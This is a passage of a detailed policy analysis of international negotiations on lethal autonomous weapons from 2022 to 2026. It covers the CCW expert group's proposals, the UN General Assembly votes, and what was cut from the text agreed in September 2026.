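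That November the parties extended the mandate for another year and asked the group to "intensify" its consideration of proposals. *Procedural tyranny continues at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2022), from the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, complained that one delegation had again overridden nearly everyone else.

### The two-tier proposals

The 2022 mandate at least produced proposals, in ten working papers that states submitted that year. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), written for UNIDIR, compared nine of these papers and an earlier French and German outline. It found that the two-tier approach was gaining wide support. Under every proposal, armies must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. Some governments thought existing law already prohibited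 such weapons, so no new rule was needed, while others wanted the prohibition spelled out, in many cases in a treaty.

They also drew the line between the two tiers in different places. In July 2022 France, Germany and six other European countries proposed banning weapons that operate "completely outside human control" and outside a responsible chain of command. The word "completely" makes this category small. The loitering munition that a colonel sends over a town for six hours would not qualify, because the colonel has chosen the area and the type of target. It would fall into the second tier, where the limits on its use would depend on how strict the regulations were.

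Eleven states, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a draft Protocol VI in the same month. It would have banned weapons designed to attack outside *meaningful* human control, a category that probably includes the colonel's munition. It would also have required the parties to report on their compliance every year. By 2023 the draft had fourteen sponsors.

China also proposed two categories, "unacceptable" weapons to ban and "acceptable" ones to regulate. It argued that a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence, because a weapon with some autonomous functions need not be indiscriminate. The agreement on two tiers was limited, because a government could support the approach and still put nearly all of its own weapons in the regulated tier.

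In their papers, Britain suggested a manual on applying existing law, and Russia described how its armed forces already train soldiers in that law and have lawyers review combat documents. Neither paper called for new binding rules.

### The articles from the United States and its partners

In March 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a set of non-binding principles and good practices. A year later, their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) turned these ideas into articles, with prohibitions first and regulations after them. The draft was the most detailed alternative to a treaty, although it looked much like one. Poland later joined the six states.

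Article 1 bars designers from making autonomous weapons that target civilians, or whose attacks would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm. It also bars weapons whose attacks would not be the responsibility of the commanders and operators using them. Developers may build an autonomous weapon only if people can anticipate and control its effects as the law requires. They should test it rigorously and consider features that limit what it targets, where it operates or how long it runs, such as a self-destruct mechanism.

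The later articles deal with use. A soldier who relies on the machine to select targets must do so in good faith and with due diligence. The lawful degree of reliance may depend on how well the machine is likely to perform, what the alternatives are, and how urgent the situation is. Before an attack, the commander should consider, among other things, whether civilians will be in the area while the weapon operates. Planners may also have to consider using an autonomous weapon if it would put civilians at less risk than another weapon.

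These rules are serious, and in places more specific than those in the treaty proposals. Before launch, the colonel would have to consider the whole town and the full six hours. But if the colonel concluded in good faith that the expected harm was not excessive, the mission could go ahead, with no fixed limit on its length and no further human decision before each strike. The articles call for good judgment before launch, much as the British defence ministry's defenders might have in 2011, but don't set a separate standard of human control over individual attacks.

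Under Article 7, the draft articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". The sponsors presented them as a clarification of existing law. A government that adopted them would have taken on no new duties, though critics could have used the text to judge its conduct.

### What the experts agreed in May 2023

The GGE had these papers before it when it met for two weeks in 2023. Damico's draft report described autonomous weapons as ones that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC noted wide support for this description, but the final report omits it and advises only that any characterisation should allow for future technology.

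The group finished in the early hours of Saturday 20 May. The day before, at Russia's insistence, it had sent observer states, international organisations and campaigners out of the room, according to Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023). The best-known conclusion is that armies must not use autonomous weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law". Article 36 called this circular, with some justification, because it forbids the use of weapons that already cannot be used lawfully. The group had also agreed nearly the same sentence in 2019.

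Two other conclusions added more, the first of them on control. The group had removed human control as a separate requirement from its 2019 report, but it now agreed that control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law", in the English wording quoted by the ICRC. The word "human" is missing, so a government could argue that software restrictions provide some of the control.

The second concerns practical limits. The United Nations' *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023) lists measures that states should take if necessary: limiting the types of target a weapon can attack, limiting the duration, geographical area and scale of its operation, and training its operators. Unlike the eleven principles, these limits directly address the problem of the six-hour search. But "if necessary" leaves each state to decide when they apply, and the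 report gives no maximum area or duration. The wording closely follows the American-led draft articles, which list the same limits among features for developers to consider. This similarity probably made the wording easier for the United States and its partners to accept.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained in *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) that all states had ended up with a position offered by "the most regressive States in the room". The ICRC was less critical, and thought the structure could serve as a basis for new rules if states added more specific ones. The group could not agree on its own future and left that decision to the parties' annual meeting in November.

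### An instrument of no particular kind

The November meeting began with another procedural dispute. Reaching Critical Will reported that Russia rejected several proposals from the chair, Argentine ambassador Federico Villegas, during a full day of debate, and that the parties met informally throughout. They discussed the new mandate only in meetings closed to observers, partly after hours.

In 2023 the parties gave the GGE two years, 2024 and 2025, to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", again by consensus. The mandate included the word "instrument", which the parties had refused in 2021. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" addressed the United States' objection that year that a mandate should not prejudge the outcome, in almost the same words.

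Supporters of a treaty secured a mandate for the experts to draft provisions instead of considering "possible measures" in general, and a later conference could put those provisions into a protocol with few changes. The mandate again mentioned the existing protocols as an example. Supporters could get no more than this in Geneva, but they could still pursue the subject at the General Assembly, which was about to adopt its first resolution on autonomous weapons.

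The United States and its partners gave up little, because the instrument could be a code of conduct and their own draft articles could supply elements for one. The group was to "formulate" elements, not negotiate an agreement, and could still recommend "other possible measures" instead. Russia, which in 2021 had opposed any new instrument except non-binding ones such as a manual, could still veto each sentence the group might produce and any later decision to make the result binding. All these states may also have found a modest concession in Geneva more attractive because they risked losing the subject to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

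Each camp could therefore work on the same text while expecting a different final document. Pecsteen had asked for this ambiguity two years earlier. It made drafting possible because the experts no longer had to settle the hardest question, which the parties would still have to answer eventually.

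## The General Assembly resolutions, 2023 to 2026

Supporters of a treaty took the subject to the General Assembly in New York because no state has a veto there. Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote. The Assembly adopts forty to fifty disarmament resolutions a year, by majority or by consensus, according to Reaching Critical Will. Human Rights Watch (2024) complained that a "handful of major military powers" had repeatedly used the consensus practice in Geneva to block negotiations. In the General Assembly, those powers could only vote against a resolution and explain their vote.

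The General Assembly's resolutions do not legally bind states, even those that vote for them. Under Article 11 of the UN Charter, the Assembly may consider the principles of disarmament and make recommendations to governments and the Security Council, but it cannot order the CCW parties to open negotiations. It can assign work to the UN's own staff, and it used its first two resolutions on autonomous weapons to obtain a report from the Secretary-General and then a meeting in New York.

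The Assembly also includes the more than sixty UN members that have not joined the CCW and so have no part in its decisions. It could look beyond the law of war, and Stop Killer Robots (2024) wanted it to consider human rights law, international criminal law, ethics, and the use of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict.

States vote on each resolution twice. They vote first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, and then in the full Assembly, usually in December. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

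| Resolution | Main request | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164–5–8 (1 November) | 152–4–11 (22 December) |
| 79/62 (2024) | Consultations in New York, open to all states | 161–3–13 (5 November) | 166–3–15 (2 December) |
| 80/57 (2025) | CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 (6 November) | 164–6–7 (1 December) |
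| Draft L.37 (2026) | CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163–5–9 (29 October) | Not known as of 5 December |

The number of votes in favour rose and fell mostly with attendance. In 2023, 177 states voted in the committee but only 167 in the full Assembly, three days before Christmas. The next year, more states voted in the full Assembly than in the committee. In that December 2024 vote, 166 of the 184 states voting were in favour, which Human Rights Watch (2024) hailed as a record. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the increase in favourable votes since the committee stage to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Support stayed between 90 and 93 per cent of the states voting throughout, even as the sponsors moved from asking for a report to asking for negotiations.

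### A report and a deadline

The 2023 resolution was cautious. The Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address the problems these weapons raise, and asked the Secretary-General to collect views from governments, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry. It asked him to publish a report reflecting "the full range of views received", but did not require the report to contain or recommend a draft treaty.

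Even so, states held eleven separate votes on individual provisions before the committee approved the whole text, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the verbatim record, includes objections from Russia and Iran. Russia said the sponsors meant to undermine the GGE and move the subject to the United Nations. It also thought they paid too much attention to human rights and ethics, and too little to the possibility that such weapons make fewer errors than people do. Iran abstained, partly because nobody had defined "lethal autonomous weapons" and because it considered human rights out of place in a disarmament committee.

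The United States voted yes, with conditions. Its delegate, Storsve, hoped the Secretary-General's report would help the GGE, but said the time was "not right" to start negotiating a binding instrument. The United States would not support "a parallel process" or anything else that weakened the GGE's central role. It still regarded the draft articles it had written with its partners as the best way forward. Its vote was one of the 164 that Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) celebrated as a step towards new law, although the American government opposed negotiating such law.

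The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had already called in 2023 for states to conclude a treaty by 2026, the last year of his term. The views he collected for the 2024 report gave him some support. Many governments and campaign groups complained in their submissions that the GGE had made no notable progress after years of deliberation, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. But those unhappy with a process have more reason to write in than those content with it, so the submissions are a poor guide to how widespread the frustration was.

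Guterres's deadline of the end of 2026 for a treaty gave campaigners a date to cite, but it never bound governments. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly "noted" his calls to begin negotiations, which in UN usage is weaker than endorsing them. By September 2026, Austria was describing a renewed appeal by Guterres and the ICRC's president as a call to conclude negotiations "as soon as possible", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That November, with about six weeks of the year left and negotiations on the treaty not yet begun, Guterres sent the CCW parties a video message. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that he urged them to "move towards negotiating" a binding instrument.

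### The New York consultations

In 2024 the sponsors made a more ambitious request, for a meeting on autonomous weapons under the Assembly's authority. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the first talks in New York that would include all states in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Russia again voted no, and also voted against ten individual paragraphs. It objected in the Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) that the sponsors were pursuing the same "unacceptable goal" as in the previous year's resolution.

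The best reason for a second forum was that the law of war does not govern most police work. Suppose a police force flew an armed drone over a riot and programmed it to fire at anyone who appeared to be holding a gun. Outside armed conflict, there are no combatants to distinguish from civilians, and nobody may weigh bystanders' deaths against a military advantage. Human rights law is much stricter and generally allows police to kill intentionally only when they cannot otherwise protect life, so an officer has to judge what this person is about to do and whether a warning or an arrest would be enough. Selecting targets by type, as Harpy's users do with radars, is already hard to defend in war and seems nearly impossible to defend in policing. A CCW protocol limited to armed conflict would not cover that drone, however good its provisions on human control were.

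Ethical questions also get a wider hearing in New York. In Geneva, opponents of autonomous weapons usually have to show that the weapons would break the law of war or that the law has a gap. But a person can think it degrading for a machine to select a human being as a target even if the machine never makes a mistake. Campaigners call this "digital dehumanisation".

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. The speakers listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) include the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, briefed delegates on its work. The main sceptics, China, Pakistan, South Korea and the United States, all spoke on the first day.

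Only 96 states attended, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), so at least 70 of the 166 governments that had voted to create the forum stayed away. Some may not have had a diplomat to spare, but voting for a meeting takes a government very little effort, and many were not prepared to attend the one they had voted for.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged states to meet again in New York and to aim for treaty negotiations in 2026. The sponsors introduced a milder resolution that autumn. In it, the Assembly "encouraged" further exchanges without specifying a place, date or format, and did not order a second round of consultations.

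### The call for negotiations

Austria and thirty co-sponsors, including Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines and Switzerland, proposed the 2025 resolution. In it, the Assembly turned its attention back to Geneva, calling on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements that the GGE was drafting, "with a view to future negotiations". It also cited Guterres's remark that the Geneva work was "moving in the right direction".

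Stop Killer Robots found this "extremely disappointing" and described it as an attempt to show that New York and Geneva complemented each other. The sponsors had reason to be careful, because the GGE was still drafting under a mandate that ran until 2026. A demand to negotiate elsewhere would have supported Russia's charge that they wanted to take the subject away from the group. In September 2025, 42 states had also told the GGE that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. That commitment is more specific than a vote in New York, but only about a quarter as many states made it.

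The 2026 sponsors were more direct. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the First Committee asked the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The timing mattered because the review conference that would decide the next mandate opened less than three weeks later. It is unclear whether the full Assembly has since voted on the draft. It acted on the committee's 2024 and 2025 resolutions in the first two days of December, but did not act on the 2023 resolution until December 22.

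Over three years, the sponsors had moved from requesting a report to requesting negotiations and lost hardly any votes. But they had kept the ambiguous word "instrument", so a government could vote for negotiations in October 2026 and still want them to produce a code of conduct. The 163 states that voted in favor wanted to move beyond discussion, but probably not all of them were ready to accept binding law.

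### Who changed sides

Russia and Belarus have opposed the resolutions from the start. India, Mali and Niger joined them in the 2023 committee vote, when China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Syria were among the eight states that abstained. In 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted no. India had stopped voting no, and by December 2025 it was not abstaining either, so it either voted yes or did not vote.

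The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records six votes against in December 2025, from Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, and seven abstentions, from Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The opponents in the October 2026 committee vote were the same states except Burundi.

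Argentina's abstention is surprising because it had co-sponsored a draft treaty, Protocol VI, in 2022, but its government had changed since then. China abstained in both 2023 and 2025, which is consistent with its heavily qualified support for a treaty.

The change in the American vote matters most. The United States voted yes in 2023, was not among the three opponents in 2024, and voted no in December 2025 and October 2026. This may be partly because the sponsors went from asking for a report in 2023 to asking for negotiations by 2026, and the United States had said all along that it was not the right time to negotiate. But this does not explain the 2025 vote very well. The United States voted no that year even though the sponsors had dropped the New York meetings, which were the part closest to the "parallel process" it had rejected.

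A change in US policy is a better explanation. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that in November 2025 the United States also opposed a separate resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one in 2024. The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Klare connects this with President Trump's aim of "global dominance" in AI. The same reasoning probably applied to the autonomous weapons vote, since the two texts overlap. The United States had become less willing to go along with resolutions that fell short of a treaty. Its view of a treaty itself changed less, as it was already negative under the previous administration.

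Few allies of the United States followed it. Of the six governments that had co-sponsored the draft articles with it in 2023, only Poland abstained in December 2025, and none voted no. The American position in New York had become closer to Russia's than to that of its co-sponsors.

### Pressure on Geneva, or a divided effort

Supporters hoped that votes in New York would put pressure on states obstructing the talks in Geneva. The best evidence of this effect is from November 2023. The First Committee voted on the 1st, and on the 17th the CCW parties agreed to let the GGE formulate elements of an "instrument", a word they had refused in 2021. The United States rejected a parallel process but promised in the same speech to work for "a strong mandate" in Geneva. Governments that wanted to keep the subject there had an obvious interest in showing that the forum worked.

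The timing does not prove that the vote caused the concession. The GGE's mandate was about to run out, so the parties had to decide something that month anyway, and they had two years of proposals to work from. A stronger vote did not produce a similar concession in 2026, when the CCW parties declined to open negotiations after 163 states had called for them. The two governments that mattered most had already voted no in New York, and they probably learned little from another lopsided result.

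Several states have objected that a second forum fragments the work. In 2023 Russia called the GGE "the only and best forum", because the states developing these weapons take part in it, and warned that the resolution would divide the discussion. The United States, under an earlier administration than the one that voted no, argued that the CCW brings together diplomats with military, legal and technical experts. In September 2026 Russia was still telling the CCW parties that talks elsewhere would be "counterproductive", and Britain called the convention "uniquely suited" to the task.

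The concern about negotiating in both New York and Geneva has some merit. If governments expect a better text in New York, they have less reason to compromise in Geneva. Two sets of rules with different definitions would leave military lawyers arguing about which one applied, and small foreign ministries would have to follow both. These problems would become serious if the Assembly negotiated a treaty without the main military powers.

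The consultations did not draw effort away from the GGE. They lasted two days and produced no rival draft, while the GGE met formally for thirty days between 2024 and 2026 and finished with a report that every party accepted. The GGE's chair came to New York to explain its work, and the sponsors kept asking the CCW to complete it. The GGE also had less trouble agreeing after 2023 than before, although losing effort to a second forum should have made agreement harder. In 2026 Austria raised a different concern about fragmentation, telling the CCW parties that without a common rule, states would adopt "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" of the law.

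The objection is also hard to reconcile with Russia's wider position. Russia wanted to keep the talks in the GGE and limit the GGE to discussion, so it would consider the subject only in a forum where it could prevent a treaty. The concern about duplication could still be valid, and the United States and Britain also preferred Geneva. But for governments that wanted binding rules, avoiding fragmentation on these terms meant giving up the only forum where no state had a veto.

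The weakness of the New York strategy was that its sponsors never made negotiating outside the CCW a very credible alternative. In October 2026 Belgium warned the First Committee that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the CCW. A government that opposed a treaty could accept this loss of confidence as long as those stakeholders had nowhere else to negotiate.

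## The text agreed in September 2026 and what was cut from it

When Belgium gave this warning, the CCW already had a text that negotiators could start from. The GGE had adopted it by consensus the month before, as the main part of the final report on its three-year mandate. The text contains more detail on autonomous weapons than Russia and the United States had accepted in any of the group's earlier reports. Both countries also helped make it weaker than earlier drafts, partly through changes in the last hours of the talks.

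### The rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. The mandate called for elements of an instrument, so he combined the proposals that states made at the first session of 2024 into a single draft and presented it at the second. It became known as the "rolling text" because he kept revising it. In a speech to the New York consultations (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, published by the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament), he called the draft his "best guess".

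Working from one draft made the talks more concrete, because delegates had to argue about particular words. It also favoured reluctant governments, which could ask for a phrase to be cut and reject the whole report if it stayed. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, opens with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government could accept a sentence in March and reject it in September.

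Observers received the December version with "cautious optimism", in the words of a headline in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026). Governments still disagreed widely when they met in March. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), several pressed for binding language requiring human judgment and control throughout a weapon's life. In den Bosch circulated a new version on 5 June and included it in a draft final report on 7 July. In August he suggested further compromises. When the last session opened on 31 August, he told delegates that they had the room for "only 30 more hours", according to the automatic transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026).

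The delegates took the hardest paragraphs, on what counts as an autonomous weapon and on the human role, to informal evening meetings, so the public record of who demanded which change is patchy. On Friday 4 September, in den Bosch announced that he was stopping the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and called everyone back for half past seven. They finished in the early hours of Saturday, although the report carries Friday's date. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement before anyone had published the text.

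### Three versions compared

The June entries in the table come from the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which commented on that draft in August, and from delegates' remarks about the draft. The September entries come from den Bosch's presentation of the final report, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), and an analysis by Aurel Sari, a legal scholar at the University of Exeter.

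| | 18 December 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an autonomous weapon | A "functionally integrated combination" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks | Components still "functionally integrated" | Components "operating together" and capable of attacking a target in a way that kills |
| Prohibitions | Weapons that cannot be used lawfully; use when effects cannot be anticipated and limited; attacks on civilians; making or transferring unlawful weapons | Same subjects | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL; nothing on making or transferring them |
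| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with five measures to ensure it | Human judgement and control, with four measures | "Control and human judgment", with measures; no mention of ethics |
| Measures across a weapon's life | Legal reviews, also after modification; realistic testing; steps against bias | Adds predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Legal reviews; people must be able to understand the weapon's use and effects; the four added terms gone |
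| Accountability | Responsibility stays with people; states train operators and investigate incidents | Same subjects | Responsibility and accountability kept |

The December text required states to confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and use them only against "military objects", but this important limit had disappeared by June. The ICRC wanted it restored in a stricter form, limiting targets to military objectives by nature. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to its normal route before the weapon strikes. The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence or approach, because it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not endanger civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. In den Bosch mentioned neither rule when he summarised the final text.

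### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The combination must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The GGE failed to agree on any such description in 2023.

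The reference to loss of life could have left a large loophole. The December version covered weapons used only to destroy equipment, but under the new wording a government might argue that a weapon aimed at radars or vehicles is excluded. In den Bosch tried to prevent this on the last day by reading some understandings into the record, which are preserved in a United Nations transcript. He said the test is what a system can do, including how it engages a target, regardless of its purpose or primary function. The group, he said, had considered proposals based on purpose or function and had not adopted them.

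On that reading the text almost certainly covers Phalanx, because the gun can destroy an aircraft with a crew as well as a missile, and its computer identifies targets by speed and course. A description based on purpose might have excluded it, since it exists to shoot down missiles, which have nobody on board. The sailors who switch it on have set the criteria for a target, but that doesn't take it outside the description. Being covered doesn't make Phalanx unlawful. It would have to meet the requirements for autonomous weapons, and it probably could, because it has a crew beside it and a narrow range of targets.

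The description more clearly covers Harpy, a munition whose users specify a type of radar signal and which then finds a particular radar. In den Bosch distinguished such a class of targets, within which the system determines what to attack, from a "specific group of targets" that the personnel have determined themselves. His example of a group was a particular formation that they had identified. Choosing a group apparently keeps a weapon outside the description, but choosing a class does not.

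If reconnaissance finds an air-defence battery with three radars and an officer sends three Harpys against it, the officer has chosen the group, even if software decides which munition dives on which radar. But if the battery has moved away and another unit nearby has switched on its radar, a Harpy may attack that radar instead, and the munition is then choosing a target within a class. The Harpy would therefore seem to fit the description only when the officer's information is out of date.

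In den Bosch's two understandings are hard to combine. A weapon's capability stays the same from mission to mission, while the difference between a group and a class depends on what people know and order before launch. He asked delegations to read the provisions "together and consistently", which suggests that a weapon able to search for its own targets should count even when someone has given it a fixed list. A government could still cite the list to argue that its munition is exempt. The understandings are only statements the chair made before the adoption, and states may dispute how much weight they carry.

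The self-steering drone is the strongest case for the capability test. The drone counts as autonomous if its software can look for another vehicle after losing the one the pilot marked, even on flights when it never does so. An army therefore could not escape the rules by promising to use the function rarely.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari welcomed the detail of the description but thought it left the main questions open. The main complaint is about the phrase "operating together", which replaced the language of functional integration. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the older wording the station was not part of the weapon. Components can operate together with much looser links than functional integration requires. In a modern network, one sensor may find a possible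 target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire. All three may be different next time, so nobody can say in advance exactly what the weapon system consists of.

In den Bosch told delegates that the new words had the same meaning and avoided terms that delegates understood differently. Sari doubted this and saw another problem with the word "capable". Read literally, it could cover any sensor or computer that might feed information to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to give each one the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. It isn't clear whether delegates intended this. A broad description is not necessarily bad for civilians, because mistakes can begin in a distant sensor as easily as in the munition, but armies would have trouble applying rules to a system if they couldn't tell what it included.

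The words "identifying" and "selecting" raise a related difficulty. In a separate working paper, Sari (2026) argues that armies select targets in stages rather than in a single act, narrowing a pool of candidates by operational and legal criteria, and that people take part in some of those stages even when the weapon is autonomous. The GGE had debated both narrow and inclusive readings of the two words. If identification includes everything from the first intelligence report onwards, a human has always intervened somewhere, and a determined lawyer could argue that hardly any weapon qualifies.

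### What the delegates removed

The final report no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch. A weapon is predictable if its users can tell how it will behave, and reliable if it behaves that way consistently. Explainability means that people can understand why the software produced its result. Traceability means that they can reconstruct which data and steps led to an attack. The December draft also lacked these terms, but in den Bosch had put them back by June.

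Pakistan made the best case for including predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability on 2 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The draft called for people to decide, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it would comply with the law, which they can only do if the weapon is predictable and reliable. The draft also required states to hold individuals accountable and investigate incidents, which Pakistan thought impossible unless traceability and explainability had been built in from the start. For example, if a self-steering drone hits a bus instead of a truck, investigators without a record of what the software was tracking may never learn whether the pilot marked the wrong vehicle or the software switched to another one.

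Russia had already told the meeting that it still did not understand what the terms meant or how anyone would apply them. It offered to work on definitions but would not accept the words undefined. The objection had some merit. Britain, which was broadly happy with the draft, said that the terms had no distinct legal meaning and suggested replacing "traceable" with "explainable", according to another United Nations transcript. Australia and Singapore wanted to add a qualifier such as "adequately", because requiring a weapon to be predictable leaves open how predictable it must be. Ukraine, whose army had more recent experience of such technology than most, called the draft "ordinary common sense" and said that any responsible user would want a predictable and reliable weapon.

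In den Bosch kept the terms in a revised draft on Thursday 3 September and added explanations of what each required, but they were cut before the text was adopted. Two days were too few for 128 governments to settle technical definitions, though the group had been meeting for three years. The text partly makes up for the loss by requiring that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which in den Bosch described as the basis of the measures across the weapon's life. This requirement covers much of what predictability was meant to achieve, but it is less useful to an investigator who needs a record after an attack.

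On the Thursday, in den Bosch himself removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Under the December version, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for the minimum needed for training and for developing countermeasures. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" would have risked weakening duties that states already had. He suggested that negotiators might return to the subject in a future instrument.

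Supporters of the paragraph had disagreed about it too. Ukraine had asked whether it was meant to be as absolute as the bans on weapons of mass destruction, and thought any other standard needed more discussion. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted a provision on the risk that exported weapons end up with someone else. Without the paragraph, the text has no direct rule against building or exporting a weapon that no army could lawfully use. Legal reviews may stop some such weapons, but they depend on each government's willingness to judge its own products.

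Human Rights Watch also reported that the delegates had removed ethical considerations and all references to design and development. The December text had still required commanders to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations", and states to take the rules into account when designing and developing a weapon as well as when using it. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the governments that had insisted on changes, but did not specify which government had insisted on which change. Russia had asked on 2 September for the whole paragraph on design and development to be deleted because, in its view, legal reviews already covered those stages.

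The text's legal scope also narrowed. The December draft linked human control to compliance with "international law, in particular IHL", but the final version refers only to IHL, according to Human Rights Watch. That leaves out most of the law that would apply if police flew an armed drone over a riot. Such uses were a main reason for taking the subject to New York.

Some other disputed provisions are not on Human Rights Watch's list of cuts, and it is harder to establish what happened to them. The most important is the ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The ICRC had called it essential. It also applies most directly to a colonel who sends a loitering munition over a town for six hours, since the colonel cannot know who will be in the streets in the fifth hour. The United States called the ban "unclear and duplicative" and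 refused to support a new prohibition on something that, in its view, existing prohibitions already covered.

The paragraph on legal reviews was number 38 on Thursday morning and number 37 when Turkey referred to it on Friday, so an earlier paragraph must have been cut or merged in between. The ban on unforeseeable effects is an obvious candidate for the cut, but delegates were also reworking four paragraphs on the human role and may have merged two of them instead.

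Russia wanted to drop the duty to review a weapon again after a significant modification, arguing that the idea of a legal review already included it. Pakistan said that such reviews matter more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier kind, and Ukraine called them an important safeguard. For example, the software update that lets a drone search for a second vehicle leaves the airframe and warhead unchanged, so an army might not think of the drone as new, even though it has become a different weapon in law. The duty was apparently still in Thursday's draft, in milder wording that allowed for differences between national obligations.

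The rule on mission parameters lasted longer. In December it required states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. A munition set to search for tanks in one area, for example, could not widen that area by itself if it found none. The rule was evidently still in the text on Friday, when Turkey recorded its view that the paragraph left room for autonomous functions within limits already authorised by a human.

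### How much control the text requires

The December wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combined rival terms that governments had disputed for a decade. "Context-appropriate" worked much like "appropriate levels" in the Pentagon's directive. The word "meaningful" did not appear in the draft, although campaigners kept using it.

In den Bosch and Turkey both referred to the later form of the requirement as "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" describes only the judgment, which makes it easier for a government to argue that some of the control may come from software. A government could argue the same from the 2023 report. Human Rights Watch still understood the final text to require "human control and judgment", and a weapon can hardly operate under human judgment if people have no control over it at all.

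According to In den Bosch's summary, the text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and lists measures that support them. The amount of control required therefore depends on what is needed to obey existing law in the circumstances. The summary includes no requirement that a person approve each target or be able to recall the weapon until impact, and no maximum length for a search.

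The requirement still has some effect. In the draft that Pakistan described, people had to decide, based on an attack's anticipated effects, that it would be lawful. If the final text keeps this, a colonel who has no idea what the munition will encounter in its fifth hour has not met the requirement. Under the eleven principles, a legal review, careful testing and a named commander would have been enough. The new text would focus on what the colonel knew and decided, which is closer to what Article 36 asked for in 2013.

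Thursday's draft also kept the practical limits agreed in 2023 on targets, duration, area and scale, and clarified them somewhat to make them easier to apply. Each government would still decide how strict to make them, so two armies could both comply with the text while conducting very different missions.

Turkey wanted to make sure that the text required no more than this. In a statement before the adoption, it said that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It interpreted the word "must" throughout the text as referring to obligations that a state already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, for example, so it did not accept that the paragraph on legal reviews gave it the duties of a member. It also denied that the paragraphs were evidence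 of customary law, which can bind states even without a treaty.

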